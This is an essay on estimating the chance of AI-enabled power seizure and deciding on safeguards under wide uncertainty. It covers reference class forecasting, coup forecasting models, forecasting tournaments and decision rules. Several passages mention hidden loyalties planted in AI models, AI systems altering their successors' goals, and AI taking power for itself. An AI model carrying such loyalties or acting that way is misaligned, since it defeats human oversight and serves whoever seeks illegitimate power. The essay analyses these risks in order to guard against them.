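The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's procedure into a working method for public projects and described it in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. A planner collects similar finished projects, calculates the percentage by which each went over budget, and adds enough to the new budget to cover the overruns seen in a chosen share of them. In the data behind the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), 80% of rail projects overran by 60% or less. A planner who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would add 60%.

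Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with 50 public projects from an earlier government review. The average cost overrun was 38% in the earlier projects and 5% in the later ones. Of the later projects, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70%.

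Some of this improvement is arithmetic, since a bigger budget is harder to exceed. Managers may also spend a generous budget because it is there, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. The method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects, which ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, a 2026 study, found a similar pattern in 33 projects. Reference classes had a much smaller average error than a rival risk analysis, but gave the better estimate in only 18 of them. In Denmark, a project worth 23.6 billion kroner missed its objectives despite reference class forecasting, according to *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*.

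According to the UK government review, the method beats others only if the past projects are similar, the projects are large enough and the class contains enough of them. By its standard, 20 to 30 similar cases are enough. The classes with hundreds of cases are the ones whose similarity to AI-enabled power seizure is disputed.

### Which classes predict best

The most direct test of ways to choose a reference class comes from company finance. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, used the records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each forecast, Theising built a class from earlier cases and checked where the firm's actual sales growth fell within that class's range. If the classes are well calibrated, 10% of firms should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. The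 table shows the average gap between the expected and actual shares of firms across nine percentiles for one-year forecasts.

| Basis of the class | Average miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Several financial measures, condensed into a few factors | 0.05 |
| Change in profit margin over six years | 0.17 |
| All firms | 0.50 |
| Firms with similar sales | 0.57 |
| Firms in the same industry | 0.73 |

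Analysts commonly compare a firm with others in its industry, but this produced worse forecasts than comparing it with all firms. An earlier paper, Theising, Wied and Ziggel's *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (2021), found that past profit margins were a good basis for a reference class. So the most natural comparison can be a poor one, and a forecaster can sometimes find this out by testing it.

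Theising tried 67,420 combinations of variables and methods for each forecast period, so the best one probably did well partly by luck. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Someone who gave every country the world's average coup rate could be right on average without knowing which countries were at higher risk. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters when forecasting sales growth, but it is half the size of a 1% probability estimate.

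Forecasters could run the same kind of test on classes of democracy. Przeworski and Limongi's class of the richest countries has passed, because none of them has had a successful coup since 1990. But coups in such countries are so rare that most other definitions of the class would have passed too.

### Political forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested political forecasts since the 1980s. In his first large study, experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates on questions such as leader turnover, according to *Long range subjective probability* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023). Their accuracy fell for more distant events, but the study had no data to show whether forecasting beyond three to five years was futile.

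Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in four US government forecasting tournaments. Each year its forecasters received 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour or less of training, which included how to use base rates. The trained forecasters' scores, based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. In the fourth year, trained forecasters also recorded which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate. The second result is weaker evidence, because people may tend to use comparison classes on easier questions.

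These questions resemble the standard question in subject, but most resolved within months, and forecasters could learn from the results. A 30-year estimate is scored only once, which barely helps distinguish between rival estimates. Thirty years without a seizure is only 1.05 times as likely if the true chance is 1% as it is if the chance is 6%. It would take about 58 independent 30-year periods without a seizure, or 1,740 years of observation, to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

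### Coup forecasting models

Jay Ulfelder published annual coup forecasts from 2012 to 2015, and the political scientists Michael Ward and Andreas Beger have built several models since. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) combined models with different themes, using 45 irregular changes of leader since 2001. Their forecast for Thailand before its May 2014 coup was about 9% over six months, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). The average country's chance was about 1%.

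Beger and Ward's 2020 model used data on leaders, elections, ethnic groups, democratic institutions and development to forecast coup attempts. Predictive Heuristics reports its results for 2010 to 2019, with each forecast using only earlier data. The model ranked a country-year with a coup attempt as riskier than one without 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But most warnings were false alarms. On a measure of how often warnings come true, the model scored 4.7%, about four times the 1.2% expected by chance. These results depend on only 18 cases.

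A model can rank countries well by coup risk and still get the probabilities wrong. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave the United States a 2% chance of a coup attempt that year, placing it 103rd of 161 countries. They attributed this seemingly high figure to infant mortality, which is higher there than in other developed countries. At 2% a year, the chance of an attempt within 30 years would be 45%, which is hard to believe. Ward and Beger also warned that their forecast of total coup attempts worldwide was probably too high, because they had trained the models on data from decades with more coups.

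A few years later, forecasters made the opposite mistake. CoupCast, a machine-learning project, estimated each country's coup risk every month from its history of coups, economy, type of government and other conditions. It gave an 88% chance of at least one coup in 2018, but none occurred, according to The Conversation (2018). An 88% forecast should miss about one time in eight, so this miss proves little. CoupCast's estimated chance of at least one coup attempt in Africa fell from 69% in 2018 to 55.5% in 2019, and the same article predicted that the continent would probably escape its cycle of coups. But *The 2021 coup pandemic* (Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël) reports that 2021 had more successful coups worldwide than any other year in two decades.

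CoupCast did identify some of the countries at risk during this wave. In May 2022 it ranked Mali's risk second only to Sudan's, and that month Mali's government said it had stopped a coup, though observers were sceptical. Reyna and Ben Hammou's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* also describes earlier peaks in the Malian estimate that probably came from scheduled elections, which the coups had cancelled. CoupCast describes a public archive of estimates that stops in August 2021, so the archive covers only the start of the wave.

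Human forecasters also had trouble estimating the rate of coups. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa in the next six months?*, the crowd's final forecast was 28%. Soldiers then took power in Madagascar in October 2025. Africa's rate of successful coups in the 2010s implies a 33% chance over six months, while the rate from January 2020 until Madagascar's coup implies 54%. The crowd had some reason to prefer the lower rate, because the continent had gone two years without a successful coup. One outcome isn't enough to show which period gives the better estimate.

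Even a test on new data can overstate a model's accuracy. Jack Goldstone's model of political instability predicted best in 1995–2004, the years his team had used to validate it, and did relatively poorly later. Coups are especially hard to predict because leaders who notice the warning signs take precautions. A recent coup is one of the clearest warning signs, adding about 10 percentage points to a country's predicted risk in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*. The United States has had no successful coups, so a model also lacks this kind of data for it.

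### Disagreement after long discussion

If track records can't settle the choice of reference class, discussion may not settle it either. The best evidence comes from studies of AI risk in general, mainly extinction and other catastrophes, rather than of people using AI to seize power. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the tournament ran from June to October 2022. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, but the groups barely converged. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

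The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts and superforecasters among the 169 participants were about equally accurate overall. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. However, the experts had given an average chance of 24.6% to AI advances that then happened, while the superforecasters had given them only 9.7%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve, but someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe.

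In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a concerned group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Rosenberg and others published the study in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

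The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) also highlights this result. So part of the dispute was about timing, which a question with a single deadline can hide.

Neither study gave participants different reference classes, so both are only indirect evidence about that choice. But they suggest that forecasters who start with estimates of 0.2% and 12% for a power seizure could argue for weeks and remain far apart.

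### How to judge an estimate

A reader who can't wait for the outcome can still check how a forecaster reached an estimate:

1. Did the forecaster name the class before knowing its rate? If not, as with the income cut-off for rich democracies, the fair test is how well the definition has worked on later cases.
2. Did the forecaster report rival classes? *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) describes how regrouping American transit projects by features such as track length and number of stations changed the extra budget that the method recommended. Its recommendation is to define similarity explicitly, test other groupings and publish the effect.
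3. Did the forecaster fix the event, the denominator and the period? Liptrot's coup estimates, for example, came without a period.
4. What observation would make the forecaster change class, and by how much would the estimate move? If the answer is that nothing would, the class is probably there to defend a conclusion.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% weight to stable democracies, with a 0.2% risk of an AI-enabled power seizure, and 20% to declining ones, with a 12% risk. The weighted average is 2.6%. The forecaster also thinks the American government has a 3% chance of openly defying the Supreme Court by the end of 2029 if the country belongs with the stable democracies, and a 30% chance if it belongs with the declining ones. The estimate should then rise to 8.6% if the government defies the court by that date, and fall only to 2.0% if it doesn't.

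Several other events could also be scored by the end of 2029:

| Event | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| V-Dem classifies the United States as an electoral autocracy | Whether the country's decline is leading to breakdown |
| At least eight coups succeed worldwide in 2027–2029 | Whether the older, higher coup rate has returned |
| A leading AI state deploys armed robots that one official can command alone | Whether soldiers still protect the government |
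| Outside auditors find a secret loyalty in an AI model already in use | Whether this route to power is practical |
| One developer's best model goes a year without a rival matching it | Whether AI leads are getting longer |

The threshold of eight successful coups in three years separates the two rates well. If there are about 1.5 successful coups a year, roughly the rate since 2003, the chance of reaching the threshold is 9%. If there are 3.3 a year, the average since 1950, the chance is 77%. The result would improve the estimate for all states, but it would not show whether the United States belongs in that class.

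The other events need equally exact definitions and someone to judge whether they happened. For example, someone judging the robot question would have to see the command rules, which governments may keep secret. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys AI experts every month through its LEAP panel, listed on the Longterm Wiki, and could also ask them about automated armies and hidden loyalties.

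## Decide on safeguards when the estimate stays wide

A government can sometimes decide on a safeguard without knowing whether the chance of a power seizure is 0.2% or 12%. A cheap safeguard can be worth its cost at either probability, but the decision on an expensive one may depend on which reference class the government trusts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a safeguard costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of an event that would cause a loss L. If the event has probability p, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. This is more than the safeguard costs if

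p > C/(rL).

With C = 1, r = 10% and L = 10,000, the threshold is 0.1%.

C and L can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. If a unit is $100 million, L is $1 trillion, or about 4% of American output in 2022. Many people would consider ten years of dictatorship in the United States much worse than that, and a loss ten times as large would lower the threshold to 0.01%. Recurring costs raise the threshold. A safeguard that costs 1 unit a year for 30 years has a total cost of 30 units and a threshold of 3%.

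The table shows which estimates of the 30-year risk would justify each of three safeguards. The safeguards cost 1, 10 and 100, and each removes 10% of the risk of losing 10,000.

| Estimate | Cheap (threshold 0.1%) | Moderate (threshold 1%) | Costly (threshold 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States as a stable democracy (0.2%) | Yes | No | No |
| Technological monopolies (0.8%) | Yes | No | No |
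| Coups in rich democracies (1%) | Yes | Break-even | No |
| Elected leaders who dismantle checks (3%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coups in all states (6%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bids for hegemony and conquests (7%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States as a declining democracy (12%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results assume that each safeguard reduces the whole risk. An audit for hidden loyalties would not stop a coup by human soldiers, so the p for that audit should be the chance of a seizure that depends on AI. Davidson's figures imply about 8%, far above the threshold for the cheap audit. At 0.04%, the lowest result from the five-link chain, even the cheap audit would cost more than it saved.

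The value of r, the share of the AI risk that audits would remove, needs the same care. Someone who thinks that secret loyalties account for a fifth of the AI risk, and that audits would catch half of them, should set r at 10%. If audits would catch only one in twenty, r falls to 1% and the threshold for the cheap safeguard rises to 1%.

### Decision rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose a government is considering the moderate safeguard and thinks the probability is between 0.2% and 12%, but can't narrow the range. At 0.2%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 2 and costs 10, so adopting it leaves the government 8 worse off. At 12%, it prevents an expected loss of 120, for a net gain of 110.

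The government could average the probabilities. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 0.2% and 12% is 6.1%, and adopting the safeguard gains 51. But with 80% of the weight on 0.2%, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.5%, and adopting it loses 5. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome similarly recommends making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value. The main worry about this approach, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, is that the policy that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude.

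Another approach is to prepare for the worst case. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that people whose preferences meet certain conditions act as if they had a set of probabilities and ranked each option by its lowest expected value across the set. One condition is that they never object to hedging between two gambles they like equally. For the moderate safeguard, the worst probability is 12%. The expected loss is then 1,200 without the safeguard and 1,090 with it, including its cost, so the government adopts it. But this decision depends only on the highest probability in the set, so adding one alarming estimate could justify a much more expensive safeguard.

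The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is more permissive. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he explained that an admissible option must maximise expected utility on at least one permitted probability distribution. Adopting the moderate safeguard is best at 12% and rejecting it is best at 0.2%, so the government may do either. Adopting the cheap safeguard is best across the whole range, so adopting it is the only admissible choice.

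Preparing for the worst can even lead to a choice that Levi's rule forbids. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Six bets are available, including these four:

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Best if the chance of heads is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Above 67% |
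| 2 | 0 | 4 | Below 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Between 40% and 67% |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Never |

Someone preparing for the worst takes bet 5, because every other bet has a lower expected payoff at some permitted probability. Levi's rule excludes bet 5, because some other bet has a higher expected payoff whatever the true probability is.

Levi's rule has its own trouble with sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an objection by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5, but a permissive rule lets the person refuse both. Elga thought that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this, then acknowledged that some can. A government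 could make a similar mistake by separately rejecting a safeguard against company executives and one against officials, when the two together would certainly be worthwhile. It can avoid this by judging them together.

The last approach is robust satisficing, which *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Analysts at the research organisation RAND often count an option as good enough if it does nearly as well as the best one available, although Mogensen and Thorstad argue against this definition. If "nearly as well" means within 10 units, adopting the moderate safeguard is good enough at every probability from 0.2% to 12%, while rejecting it is good enough only up to 2%, so the government adopts the safeguard.

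Comparing how much of the range each option covers can bring back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. Suppose the safeguard costs 30 instead of 10. Adopting it is now good enough from 2% upwards, and rejecting it is good enough up to 4%. Which option covers more of the range then depends on the scale. If the government spaces the probabilities evenly, adoption covers 85% of the range and rejection 32%. If it uses a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 0.2% to 2% is as long as the step from 2% to 20%, adoption covers 44% and rejection 73%. As a possible defence, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that measuring part of the range need not mean estimating the chance that the true probability lies there. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, and the government would still have to choose a scale.

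The table applies all four rules to the three original safeguards.

| Rule | Cheap | Moderate | Costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with equal weights and the arithmetic mean | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Preparing for the worst case | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Levi's rule | Adopt | Either | Either |
| Robust satisficing, within 10 of the best option | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

The cheap safeguard passes under every rule because it is better at every probability in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice objectively rational, and a choice that does better in the worst case subjectively rational. The moderate and costly safeguards are rational only in the subjective sense. A government can defend the cheap safeguard to anyone who accepts the range and the estimates of C, r and L. If it adopted either of the others, it would also have to defend its attitude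 to uncertainty.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or a history of good forecasts. Scientists can justify estimates for large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class or reliable theory for human extinction from AI.

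A good record on ordinary political questions also can't show whether a forecaster's 1% estimate for a rare event should have been 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person did worse than someone who reported the true probabilities.

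They also object on grounds of political legitimacy, because they believe a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open-weight models would owe an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them, and "an expert guessed 10%" would not be good enough. They do not object to private organisations using such forecasts.

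The argument applies less strongly to power seizures than to extinction. No species has gone extinct because of AI, but small groups have seized states hundreds of times, and the record for rich democracies supports at least a rough upper bound on the risk without AI. The argument still applies almost fully to the risk that AI adds, because Davidson's estimate and the five-link chain both rest mostly on judgement.

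Narayanan and Kapoor also compare expected-value arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a forum post about longtermism, similarly criticizes calculations that give little weight to uncertainty as long as the stakes are enormous. The break-even rule is open to the same abuse. If L is 10 billion instead of 10,000, a safeguard that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk passes at a probability of one in a billion, which nobody could tell from zero.

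Limiting L to a loss that people can recognise and discuss is a partial answer. The cheap safeguard passes at 0.2% when the loss is only 10,000, so it can be justified without astronomical stakes. Large stakes also magnify a safeguard's side effects. When L is 10 billion, a safeguard that accidentally makes a seizure one in a billion more likely does ten units of expected harm. Its cost then hardly matters compared with whether it lowers or raises the overall risk, which may be very hard to know.

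One of the essay's readers argued that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that a probability of disaster doesn't provide this. It is fairly clear what doing nothing would mean for climate change, but not for AI, because companies already try to make their AI systems controllable in order to sell them. In the break-even rule, r may therefore be harder to estimate than p.

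Another reader, Aryeh Englander, replied on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a confident claim about a risk they consider too uncertain to quantify. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

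A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pay for audits. If it doesn't pay because it can't justify any probability, it spends the same as a government that is sure the probability is below 0.1%. Under the break-even rule, officials don't need a precise forecast, only an explanation of why they think the risk is above the threshold. This is easier to explain for a cheap safeguard than for a ban on open-weight models.

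### The case for making it a priority

Despite high uncertainty about both the risk and the solutions, 80,000 Hours considers AI-enabled power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, partly because of the harm it could cause. Rulers who no longer needed anyone's cooperation could commit atrocities without losing power, and AI systems could keep enforcing the rulers' wishes after they died. Even kind rulers might permanently impose their own moral mistakes, as the Victorians or Romans could have done with such power.

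The other part is that few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen, many of them part-time, and in September 2025 the only public round of grants it knew of was worth $4 million. This is an argument about r and C, not p. The first few million dollars spent on detecting secret loyalties may pay for the easiest and most useful work, so a given amount of money could remove more risk than in a crowded field. The problem may also be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that it may be too hard to solve, but notes that nearly everyone has an interest in solving it, including most powerful people, who could lose out to a rival.

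Its advice is more cautious than its ranking. It suggests that most people should keep the risk in mind without working on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Detailed accounts of how to seize power might inspire someone to try, and people who think their rivals are planning to seize power may try to do so first. Audits and transparency rules are harder to misuse than such accounts.

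### Safeguards that trade one risk for another

The most attractive safeguards reduce several risks at once. For example, audits for hidden loyalties make it harder for an executive to tamper with a model's goals, and would help catch AI systems that try to change the goals of their successors. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the models, the training data and the code used to train them. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

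Other safeguards reduce one danger by increasing another.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Risk it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter security at AI companies | Insiders or thieves tampering with models | A few companies keeping their lead for longer |
| Wider access to the best AI systems | One group having much better AI than everyone else | Misuse, for example to make biological weapons |
| More government oversight of AI companies | A seizure by company executives | A seizure by government officials |
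| A single central AI project | Developers neglecting safety in order to win a race | A seizure by whoever controls the project |

80,000 Hours thinks tighter security would reduce the concentration of power overall, because the benefit of making secret loyalties harder to plant outweighs the harm of slowing the spread of AI. Wider access may be safe if developers can prevent misuse, or if they give the most dangerous capabilities only to trusted bodies such as legislatures and auditors.

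Centralising AI development is harder to judge. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would lower the chance that AI systems take power for themselves by one percentage point, but make a power seizure by people 50% more likely. If both outcomes are equally bad, centralising reduces the total risk only when the chance of a seizure without it is below 2%. A government that relies on the 1% from coups in rich democracies should then centralise, while one that relies on the 3% from elected leaders should not. The choice of reference class can thus reverse a decision when the safeguard increases the risk being estimated. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build protection against coups into any central project.

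A leader could also try to remove a safeguard before using AI to seize power. Forethought accepts that this would work against many of its proposals. But it thinks no single person could remove some of them, such as software-enforced terms of service, and that people may never consider seizing power if they don't see a clear opportunity. r should be higher for safeguards that are hard to remove than for those a president or chief executive could cancel with one order.

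### Why ranking causes needs a narrower estimate

A government can adopt a cheap safeguard if it knows only that the safeguard does more good than it costs, but to rank causes it has to know whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Each unit spent on the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 2 if the chance of a seizure is 0.2%, and 120 if it is 12%. Suppose that a unit spent on preparing for pandemics reliably prevents a loss of 20. The safeguard is the better use of money only if the chance of a seizure is above 2%, which is twenty times the chance at which it breaks even. The estimates based on elected leaders and on coups in all states are above 2%, but the estimate based on coups in rich democracies is not.

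In practice the figure for pandemics would also be uncertain, so the ranking could be even less reliable. But a funder doesn't always have to choose one cause. If the first audits are cheap and later ones find less, the funder can pay for the first ones and spend the rest of its money on pandemics, without deciding which problem is more important overall.

Better estimates are therefore worth most when the decision is expensive. Suppose a government gives an 80% chance to the 0.2% estimate and a 20% chance to the 12% estimate. Adopting the moderate safeguard now has an expected gain of

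0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 110 = 15.6.

If research could show which estimate was right, the government would adopt the safeguard only if it was the 12% estimate, and the expected gain would be 0.2 × 110 = 22. The research would be worth up to 6.4 units if it finished before the safeguard was needed. It would be worth nothing for the cheap safeguard, which the government would adopt whatever the result.
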